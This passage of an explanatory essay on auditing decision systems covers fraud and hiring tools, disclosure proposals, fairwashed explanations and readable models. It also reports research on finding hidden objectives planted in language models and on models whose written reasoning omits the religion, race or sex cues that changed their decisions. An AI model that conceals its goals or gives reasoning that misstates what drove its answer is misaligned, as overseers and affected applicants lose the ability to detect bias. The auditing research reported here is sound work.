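Average success across the tools ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent, depending on how the researchers had trained the model being investigated. These rates are generous in one respect, since a real auditor could hardly accuse a company of ten hidden purposes and count one correct guess as success. But the investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. The researchers also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in other ways.

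Newer methods are promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because they showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and much more often than an unmodified model did. The perfect score therefore applies to behaviours that are fairly easy to notice once someone knows where to look. *Spilling the Beans* instead trains a model to report its own objectives, which does not require access to activations or the original training data.

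Both methods involve retraining the model, so an outsider would need the weights or the owner's cooperation. A company with something to hide is unlikely to cooperate, and an honest one may also have reasons to refuse.

### Reasons to keep a rule secret

Suppose an insurer's fraud detector flags any claim for more than $5,000 made in the first 30 days of a policy, and catches 150 of the 200 fraudulent claims the insurer receives each year. If the insurer publishes the rule, people planning a fraud can wait until day 31. If half of those now caught do so, the detector will catch only 75. Honest customers gain little from knowing the rule, because they do not choose when their losses occur.

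Kroll and colleagues make the same point about tax audits and airport security. If some cases are chosen at random, a person who knows the rule still cannot be sure of avoiding selection. This reduces gaming but does not eliminate it.

Competitors are another concern. If a vendor has to publish a hiring model it spent years developing, a rival can copy it for free, and other vendors may decide that developing one is not worth the work.

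Disclosure can also harm the people whose data a system uses. A lender might have to reveal someone's finances to explain fully how it reached a credit decision. Even the fact that the tax authorities chose someone for an audit may be sensitive. Removing names is not always enough, as the Stanford students showed when they identified the anonymous tennis players.

### When people can game a system

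Since their earlier article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg have argued that these dangers are real but that companies and governments exaggerate them. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone had begun to feel people were sometimes using gaming as an excuse.

They define gaming as making oneself look more deserving than one is. Disclosing a feature allows serious gaming only if four conditions hold: the feature is a loose stand-in for what the decision should depend on, people can change it, changing it takes little effort or money, and the change does not make them more deserving.

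In the original dispatcher tool, distance from the depot meets all four. An applicant could gain a point by giving the address of a cousin who lives ten kilometres closer. Years of experience mostly fail the test, because an employer can check false claims and real experience makes someone a better dispatcher. If career gaps have no bearing on the work, an applicant who hides one is correcting the tool's mistake. Cofone and Strandburg count this as a benefit of disclosure, and give the similar example of a woman who removes signs of her sex from her CV.

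So the company could publish two of its three features at little risk. It could also disclose what the model predicts. Cofone and Strandburg slightly overstate the case when they consider this impossible to game because the designer chooses it. Applicants cannot change the target, but if they learned that the company wanted people who would stay on low pay, they could pretend in an interview to have no ambitions.

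### Who should decide what stays secret

The 2026 article is mainly about whether a system's owner can be trusted to make these judgements. Its argument has four steps.

Secrecy about what a system is meant to do begins with a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully observe what it does. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the government agencies and private companies that make important decisions about people as its agents. The agents' interests differ from the public's. An employer, for example, pays for improvements to its software, while most of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant. Disclosure also exposes the employer to lawsuits and bad publicity, while the benefits go mostly to other people. Automation moves the important choices from the recruiter to whoever designs or buys the system, but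 the problem remains.

The agent may also focus on avoiding the errors it will be blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a crime-prediction program whose predictions were wrong at least 99.4 percent of the time. They argue that a police department will complain if such a program misses a crime but has little reason to complain about false alarms.

It is debatable whether a private company is the public's agent. Cofone and Strandburg base the claim on anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws, and do not try to settle how far a company's duties extend. The rest of their argument does not depend much on this, because even someone who thinks an employer owes the public only obedience to the law needs a way to check that it obeys.

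The second step is to disclose each group's outcomes and error rates. An overall error rate, like a pooled selection rate, can hide a difference between groups. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time overall is wrong 3 percent of the time for one group and 35 percent of the time for another. Publishing each group's figures would not give competitors anything to copy or help anyone cheat.

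The third step is to shift the burden of proof to the owner, who must give a good justification for any suspicious pattern in the figures or disclose more. The strongest warning is a difference between groups. High rates of every kind of error are also a warning, and they weaken the owner's case for secrecy, because a bad system contains little worth copying. If a system already gives benefits to many people who do not deserve them, and its owner does not seem to mind, fear of gaming is probably not the real reason for secrecy. An owner who cannot produce any error rates has failed a minimum standard, and legislators could ban the system until the owner produces them.

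The last step is to give different information to different audiences. The public could see the outcomes, the error rates, the sources of the training data and the system's objective. An independent auditor or a government agency could examine the code and the model. In a lawsuit, a judge could restrict the details to the other side's lawyers and experts. Approved researchers could have access limited to certain kinds of test.

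Cofone and Strandburg admit that these go-betweens have their own interests, and they recommend paying attention to how auditors are funded, since an auditor paid by the company may not want to displease it. They consider government agencies best suited to overseeing private companies. Auditors would also need to know both data science and the field in question, and few people understand both.

### Trying the proposal on a fraud detector

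Suppose the insurer publishes these figures for two ethnic groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 120 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Honest claims | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Honest claims flagged | 78 (1%) | 98 (5%) |

The detector catches the same share of fraud in each group, but honest people in group B are five times as likely to be suspected. The table does not reveal the 30-day rule. The insurer now has to explain the difference, perhaps by telling a regulator in confidence that many people in group B are recent immigrants with new policies. The regulator can then ask whether a different rule would catch as much fraud without this effect. The proposal works well here for finding a bias while protecting a secret.

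Getting the figures is harder because the insurer investigates only the claims it flags, so it has no direct count of the fraudulent ones it missed. If it looks more closely at group B, it will also find more fraud there and may conclude that the detector's flags are justified. One solution is to investigate a random sample of all claims, which fits Cofone and Strandburg's suggestion of reviewing some cases more intensively. Random checks also make the detector harder to game.

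Fraud is also a difficult case for Cofone and Strandburg's claim that accurate systems are rarely easy to game. They recognize exceptions but consider them unusual. For example, if only gang members use a certain hideout, visiting it is an excellent sign of membership, but the gang can move once it learns that the police are watching. Such cases may be common in fraud detection, because many warning signs work only while criminals don't know about them. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal allows for this by limiting disclosure of the details to an oversight body if the system's owner can explain why no equally accurate rule would be safe to publish.

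### Trying it on a hiring tool

The company has less reason for secrecy in hiring, but errors there are even harder to measure. Suppose half the men and half the women who applied to be dispatchers would do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 150 |
| Would do the job well | 100 | 75 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Selected and would do well | 48 (80% of those selected) | 24 (80% of those selected) |
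| Would do well but rejected | 52 (52% of good applicants) | 51 (68% of good applicants) |

The company sees only the people it selects, and the men and women among them are equally good. It therefore has no reason to be dissatisfied with the tool, even though the tool rejects a much larger share of good women than of good men. Cofone and Strandburg suspect that something like this can happen whenever software does the first round of screening. The employer wastes an interview if an unsuitable applicant gets through, but it loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting a good applicant when there are plenty of others.

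The last row of the table would expose the problem, but no employer could fill it in, because employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have done. Companies may therefore estimate errors from their training data, which would not help against masking. If the owner has defined a good applicant as someone the old recruiters would have hired, a tool that copies those recruiters will appear to make few errors for either sex. The hospital software similarly benefited when evaluators judged it by how well it predicted costs.

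Cofone and Strandburg's fallback is to look at outcomes, here the impact ratio of 0.67. A vendor cannot hide that ratio through its choice of training data, but could still hide it by averaging over many jobs.

At present, a rejected woman has to find out that the tool penalizes career gaps and then show that it should not. Under the proposal, the company would instead have to respond to the ratio by showing that people with gaps make worse dispatchers. It could interview a random sample of rejected applicants and see how many seem suitable. If it had no evidence, it would have to disclose the features, the training records and the outcome it had trained the tool to predict, which might reveal its real purpose. Cofone and Strandburg want the figures to trigger an inquiry rather than prove that a company broke the law, so a company with a good explanation could keep its model secret.

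### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll and colleagues are concerned instead with whether an organization actually follows its rule. Even if it publishes the rule, a person it singles out may wonder whether an official picked them on a whim. They propose using cryptography to prove that the organization applied one fixed rule in every case, without revealing the rule. They call this consistent use of a rule procedural regularity.

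It first makes a commitment, which works like putting the rule in a sealed envelope. Before it receives any applications, the company calculates and publishes a number:

c = H(f, r)

Here f is the rule, r is a long random number that the company keeps secret, and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can work out the rule from c, and the company cannot later substitute another rule, because it could not find one that gives the same c.

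The company then makes each decision and issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. The man puts both balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again, and the friend says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. A long run of correct answers therefore convinces the man that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

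For an applicant with information x who received decision y, the company proves that it knows an f and an r for which

H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y

She can check that the decision came from the rule in the envelope and that the company used the right information about her. Other applicants can do the same, and because c is the same for everyone, the rule is too. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a system of this kind that produces records anyone can verify. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to governments that keep their rules for accessing private data secret. Its system produces records that officials cannot backdate.

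Lotteries need an additional safeguard. The US government gives out some visas by lottery, and an official who disliked the result could run the program again until the people they favored won. A computer can do this thousands of times in a few minutes, and each result would look like a legitimate draw. Kroll and colleagues therefore want the random choices to be binding, unpredictable, and outside the operator's control.

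The method suits the fraud detector because the insurer can keep its 30-day rule secret and still prove that it did not single anyone out. It could also have helped with Grok, because if xAI had committed to a set of instructions, any change by an employee would have made the proofs fail. Users still would not have learned what the instructions were.

But a biased rule can easily pass this test. The dispatcher tool subtracts 1.5 points from every applicant's score for each year out of work, so the company could prove regularity while turning away mothers. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a good rule. It can be extended to prove certain facts about the rule's content, such as that a lender's model does not use race, but the model could still use proxies for race. A company could in principle prove something more useful, such as that its impact ratio for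 a particular job is above 0.8, but someone would first have to decide which measure of fairness it should meet.

The method could strengthen Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, which relies on auditors who examine a model in private. A commitment would let an auditor confirm that the model they examined was the one later used to decide real applications. It would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

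## Whether explanations help people notice bias

A cryptographic proof can show a rejected applicant that the company used the same rule for everyone, but not why the rule rejected her. A post-hoc explanation is meant to give her that reason. A separate method produces it after the decision, usually for one person at a time. If such explanations also helped people notice bias, a company could use a complicated model and still be open about how it treats people.

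### Three ways to explain a rejection

Feature attribution divides a score among the features. It starts from a base value, usually the average score, and adds a contribution for each feature:

score = base value + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

In the original dispatcher formula, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has five years of experience and one year out of work, and lives 15 kilometres from the depot. The base value is then 10 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 7. The table breaks down the score of an applicant who got 8 but needed 10 to reach a recruiter.

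| Feature | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 6 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Years out of work | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Kilometres from the depot | 10 | 15 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | +1.0 |

Models that are not simple sums are harder to explain. A method called LIME makes small changes to the applicant's details, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to average the change each feature makes when the features are added in every possible order. Both can obscure effects that depend on a combination of features. For the network that penalized only applicants with both a long career gap and school-hours availability, SHAP would split the two-point penalty equally between the two features if the baseline were an applicant with neither. A reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that everyone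 with a long gap loses a point.

The table is accurate, and the applicant could use it to correct a mistake, such as a career gap she never had. But it does not show that women have longer gaps than men, so nothing in it suggests that the tool treats the sexes differently.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a lender might tell a woman who earns 30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she had earned 35,000. If the lender requires 35,000 from women and 30,000 from men, the explanation is true, but it does not show her that a man with her income would have got the loan.

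Any one of several changes could usually have reversed a decision, and the company chooses which to report. The dispatcher applicant needed two more points, which she could have gained with another year of experience or 16 fewer months out of work. The company can always cite experience and never mention career gaps. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected customer to double their income, when belonging to the favoured group would have been enough.

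The third kind of explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. An applicant with a long employment gap might see three earlier applicants with long gaps, all rejected, and conclude that the company is consistent. The most revealing comparison would be with a man who has the same experience but no gap, but the method is less likely to select him because he is less similar.

### Explanations that look innocent

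Choosing a flattering explanation is a form of fairwashing. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define this as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They studied explanations that imitate a complicated model with a short list of if-then rules. Many different lists can imitate a model about equally well, so a dishonest company can publish one that looks fair.

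In one test, the complicated model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The share of people it classed as high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The researchers found a list of rules that agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of people but had a difference of only 5.8 points. That level of agreement leaves plenty of room to hide a bias. In a group of 500 men and 500 women, the rules would disagree with the model on 92 people, and reversing the decisions for 36 of the men would be enough to shrink the difference from 13 points to 5.8.

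The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida. The best list reduced the racial difference from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8 percent of people, so a careful auditor might not accept it as an explanation.

Fairwashing a single decision is easier because the rules have to match the model for only one person. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 rejected women in the income data and, for each one, found rules that gave the same decision as the model and showed no difference between men and women with similar details. A follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, showed that misleading stand-ins can also fit people they were not built to explain and carry over to other models. The researchers expect these stand-ins to be difficult to detect in practice.

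Stand-ins built in good faith can mislead too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong somewhere, since a stand-in that always matched the model could replace it. These errors can also make a system appear biased when it is not. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the connection between race and those two features. If the fitted formula has a different form from the real one, it can give race a weight that race does not have in the system itself. This objection does not affect the unequal error rates, which ProPublica calculated without a stand-in.

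### More detail, less suspicion

A company can mislead people without saying anything false. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts, without using law graduates' grades, that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model is still right 93.7 percent of the time because nearly everyone in the data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 percent of the time.

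The researchers recruited 83 people online and asked each to judge whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with other people, and three similar past candidates.

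The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, against an average of 69.5 percent in the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the groups that saw more. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender.

All the extra information was true, but the researchers had chosen it to mislead. They left out feature attributions, which would have pointed to race and gender, and gave the accuracy figure without the 94.8 percent for comparison. The panel of similar candidates showed whether those people had actually passed the exam, not what the model predicted for them. Only a fraction of the Black men in the data had failed, so the panel helped hide that the model would fail all of them.

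The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate detail can lead people to agree without good reason, but it did not test the explanations an honest developer would offer. The fairness ratings were less clear-cut than the agreement figures. People with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in both other groups, but their ratings for gender, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

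### When the biased feature is visible

Feature attribution does better when the model uses a protected trait openly. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most of them not experts, a model that recommended loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It approved 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women in a test sample. Each participant saw seven examples explained with one style of chart. One example compared a man and a woman who were identical except for sex but received different recommendations.

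The better people understood the charts, the less they tended to trust the model, mainly because they saw more bias in it. To find the cause, the researchers ran three experiments, each comparing two versions of the material. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
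|---|---|---|---|
| Giving each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex chart | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two rows are encouraging because clearer charts made the bias easier to see and people trusted a fairer model more. The last row is less encouraging because people saw less bias and trusted the model more when only the chart had changed. A company that wants to look fair can therefore choose charts in which people see less bias.

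The charts listed sex, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it used sex and age. They may have been reacting to the presence of those features rather than to unequal treatment, and a proxy such as a career gap would not alert them in the same way.

Goyal, Nguyen and Baumler (2023) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used a protected feature, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, people who saw explanations tended to agree more with the model's biases. When the model used a proxy, people recognized the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions if they were told that the model was biased or that the proxy was correlated with the protected feature. This suggests that a recruiter would not notice bias in the −1.5 in the dispatcher table unless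 told that women have longer career gaps.

Models that read text can also be biased by reacting directly to the name of a group. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that decide whether an online comment is hate speech. To measure bias, they replaced the name of one group with another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and recorded how much the model's estimate changed. They tested whether 16 variants of attribution methods assigned a larger contribution to the group's name in comments where replacing it changed the estimate more. They left out models that write a chain of thought, because those models' answers depended mostly on the written reasoning rather than on the comment.

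The results varied greatly by method. On comments about race, a method that deletes a word and measures how much the output changes had a correlation of 0.66 with the replacement test for BERT, an older language model. Two other methods had correlations of only 0.06. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the best correlation was 0.32. Attributions were also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Running the replacement test on a separate sample of comments worked better and often took less computing.

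The researchers also asked six people to judge from the attributions how much each of 48 predictions relied on racial bias. The correlation between these judgements and the replacement test's results ranged from −0.08 to 0.43, depending on the attribution method. The method they found easiest to interpret had a correlation of only 0.12, so a method that seems clear may still be a poor guide to bias. Six people are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

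### Displays that compare groups

A different approach is to show people how a system treats whole groups. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FairAware, a dashboard designed with help from human resources specialists for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows how often each group receives a suggestion, three other measures of fairness and an overall score. The researchers invented records for 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which biases the data contained.

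Researchers asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose a trait, such as age, and name the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" instead of "female". The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but those who understood the measures better did not. Even after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43.2 percent on a test of understanding. They could evidently find the group that scored worst on a measure without knowing what the measure meant. That is enough to flag a possible bias, but not to decide what to do about it. Only ten people used the page designed to help them find what else might have contributed to a bias.

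The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). An employer that chooses its most confident person to check for bias may not be choosing the one who understands the figures best.

This study had no comparison group without the dashboard, so it cannot show how much the dashboard helped. Its participants also knew they were looking for bias, whereas recruiters normally focus on choosing whom to hire.

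Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed people information about an AI's bias while they made decisions. They recruited 48 Americans, Black men, Black women, White men and White women in equal numbers, to decide whether to grant people parole. The profiles came from the Broward County data, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history. Each participant made some decisions unaided, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. The advice recommended parole equally often for every group, and the amount of bias shown on each chart was random.

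For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of Black and White candidates refused parole, ignoring which group did worse, and did the same for men and women. The last row of the table, calculated separately, shows the average difference that would result if participants tossed a coin for every candidate.

| | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
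| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average difference by race (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Average difference by sex (points) | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Difference expected from coin tosses (points) | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced bias compared with unaided decisions. They describe the improvement over AI advice alone as marginal in their abstract but significant in their conclusion.

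As with the coin tosses, the number of decisions could also explain the result. Someone who decides on four Black and four White candidates at random will often refuse more people from one group by luck. With 16 from each group, these chance differences tend to even out. The racial differences in the table fall almost exactly as they would if nobody had been biased in any of the three conditions. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but these figures make that hard to accept. The study is therefore weak evidence that the charts changed anyone's decisions. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts, rating its ease of use at 65.2 out of 100, compared with 75.8 unaided.

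### What people need to see

In these studies, adding information helped people notice bias only if it was about how the model treated groups. People noticed bias when a display named the disadvantaged group, as FairAware did, when someone told them what a proxy stood for, or when the chart showed a protected trait. They did badly when they saw a lot of information about one candidate, or a proxy with nothing to connect it to a group. This pattern is fairly consistent, but no experiment has tried all of these displays on the same model, so any explanation of why some worked has to come from comparing studies that differ in other ways.

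The bar exam model predicted that no Black men would pass and that everybody else would. A two-row table showing this would have made the bias hard to miss, but the participants had to infer it from eight candidates, and nobody had told them to look for it.

Averaging feature attributions by group can provide information about the groups. Suppose 200 men and 150 women applied to be dispatchers, and the men had spent an average of 0.4 years out of work and the women 1.8 years, which fits the overall average of one year.

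| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average years out of work | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average contribution to the score | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| Selected | 30% | 20% |

Career gaps put women 2.1 points behind men on average, which is more than a year of experience is worth. These numbers come from the same calculation as the individual explanation, but a recruiter can now see both the difference in selection and a likely cause.

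A rejected applicant cannot make this table, because she has only her own explanation. The company can make it only if it has recorded applicants' sex. A rule that requires companies to explain individual decisions may therefore help people correct errors in their own records without anyone comparing men with women.

### Using models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid stand-ins altogether. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, because such a model is its own explanation and cannot disagree with itself. One example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

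1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in the Broward County data by looking for the list with the lowest value of

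share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. When λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the cases. The resulting list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1 percent of items wrongly and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake.

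Rudin calls it a myth that simple models make worse predictions from tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. In her team's project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the methods they tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

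COMPAS is not the best test of this claim because it is a questionnaire designed by experts, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its maker published it. The comparison shows that three rules can match a long secret questionnaire, but not that they can match the best neural network. Kaufman and colleagues hold the more common view that readable models often miss complicated interactions between features. Text and images are harder still, because they don't come as a short list of meaningful features. Rudin thinks researchers can make image models readable in some ways without losing accuracy, and wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes use that needed an unreadable model. A hiring tool that interprets free-form answers might be such a use.

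Policymakers can act without settling this in general. Rudin suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require any organization that introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The organization would then have to try them, and others could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of readability. Vendors would probably resist both rules, since few customers would pay per use for a model consisting of three rules that fit on a card. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum to create readable models and release them to the public.

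Readable models can also be biased. The rules above predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Anyone can see this and object to it, which supports Rudin's view that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. Racial bias is harder to see because the rules don't mention race but use prior offences, which uneven policing can turn into a proxy for race. A reader who doesn't know this will see only a reasonable rule about repeat offenders, much like the participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment who missed bias through proxies. Readability also doesn't resolve the conflict between measures of fairness, because Chouldechova's equation applies to any model.

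The original dispatcher tool was readable from the start, with only three weights, and it still selected women at two-thirds of the rate for men. But once someone has counted the selections by sex, a readable model makes it much easier to find the cause and test a change. An auditor can trace the difference to the weight on career gaps, set that weight to zero, and recalculate all 350 scores in a spreadsheet to see how many more women the tool would select.

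## Whether a language model's reasoning and internal activations reveal its biases

A large language model has too many weights for an auditor to find one that reveals a bias, set it to zero and recalculate the scores. But the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and anyone with access to its weights can record its internal activations. Either might help the auditor work out why two similar applicants got different answers. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to inspect because it is in plain language, but it often omits a factor that changed the decision.

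### Factors missing from the reasoning

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such omissions. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically changes a model's decisions and the reasoning seldom cites it as a justification. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, and leave others to judge whether a shift is unfair. The search has four steps:

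1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion or the formality of the writing. It does not see any decisions.
2. For each factor, a language model rewrites many applications in two versions that are meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which the decision flips.
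4. Another language model reads the reasoning for the flipped pairs. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30 percent of them, the researchers drop it, because an attentive reader could have found it.

Some flips will happen in both directions, since a small change in wording can tip a close decision. McNemar's test checks whether the flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. If b pairs flip one way and c pairs flip the other, a common version of the test computes

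χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model approves 60 loans only when the applicant writes formally and 30 only when the applicant writes casually. Then χ² is 29²/90, or 9.3, and a value that large would occur by chance in about 2 of every 1,000 tests. That is good evidence if the researchers tested only formality. If they tested 100 factors, the threshold would be 1 in 2,000 (0.05/100), and formality would not meet it. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for the number of factors in this way, so they probably miss some small effects.

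The researchers tested Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every model had at least one unverbalized bias. These biases shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Those involving gender all favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity all favoured minorities. They also found biases that few auditors would think to test for. Both Gemma models approved more loans for people who wrote formally, and QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job whose description did not mention languages.

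In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, with a different religious affiliation for the applicant in each version. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the two decisions differed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read the reasoning for either version alone would have seen only ordinary financial reasoning.

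The researchers checked the search by instructing a Gemma model to favour or disfavour particular factors, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret. The search classified 92.5 percent of the 80 cases correctly, missing 6 of the 40 secret biases and correctly discarding all the open ones. Its main weakness is that it can test only the factors a language model suggests. The rewritten applications can also be odd. One gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, and the model under test may react to the unusual combination instead of the religion.

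Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same omission in hiring decisions. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different decision when only the signals of the candidate's race or sex were changed. The model never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning. For example, it assessed one résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, it noted long experience, a background in government or military work and an unpolished format. It concluded that Williams's skills would transfer and recommended an interview, but it concluded that Baker might not be in the top tier.

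Comparing bias in a model's reasoning with bias in its answers gives weaker evidence. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked five small models questions that invite stereotypes, such as who committed a crime when the text gives no clue. They used a larger model to classify each chain of thought as biased or unbiased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

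Biased reasoning therefore gives a reader some reason, though not a strong one, to expect a biased answer. The true connection could be closer than these figures suggest, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased and relied on another model to judge the reasoning, and mistakes in either would lower the correlation. All five models also answered more fairly after the researchers added unbiased reasoning to the prompt, so written reasoning can influence an answer without fully explaining it.

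### When the reasoning names the group

Sometimes the reasoning does mention a protected trait. One factor related to race appeared in the reasoning of 6 percent of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5 percent of Grok's. For instance, Grok's reasoning included remarks that an applicant's name suggested she belonged to an underrepresented minority. In admissions, the reasoning counted this in the applicant's favour, but in loan decisions it described such details as irrelevant.

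When a model mentions race but says it made no difference, a reader cannot tell from the text whether that is true. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as citing the factor, so their search discards the case even if the factor changed the decision. Their results may therefore make Grok look better than it should.

Other models have openly used stereotypes in their reasoning. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked six models to continue sentences, including one about a Muslim man who walks into a shop with a backpack. In 34.2 percent of the chains of thought that led to a stereotyped ending, at least one step cited a supposed statistic about the person's group. Someone monitoring the reasoning for such statements would therefore catch about a third of the stereotyped endings.

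Reasoning can also reveal why a cue has the opposite of its intended effect. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added cues meant to push models, including GPT-5.2, towards one group of people in a medical triage problem. When a demographic cue instead pushed a model away from that group, the model's reasoning typically discussed discrimination or fairness. Auditors can investigate such passages further, but they cannot conclude from the absence of one that the demographic trait had no effect.

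Outsiders often cannot read a model's full reasoning. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI returned summaries of their models' reasoning, while the full text was available for DeepSeek and Qwen3.5. An employer that buys a tool built on a closed model may therefore be checking a summary of an already incomplete account of the model's reasoning.

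### Reasoning can create differences

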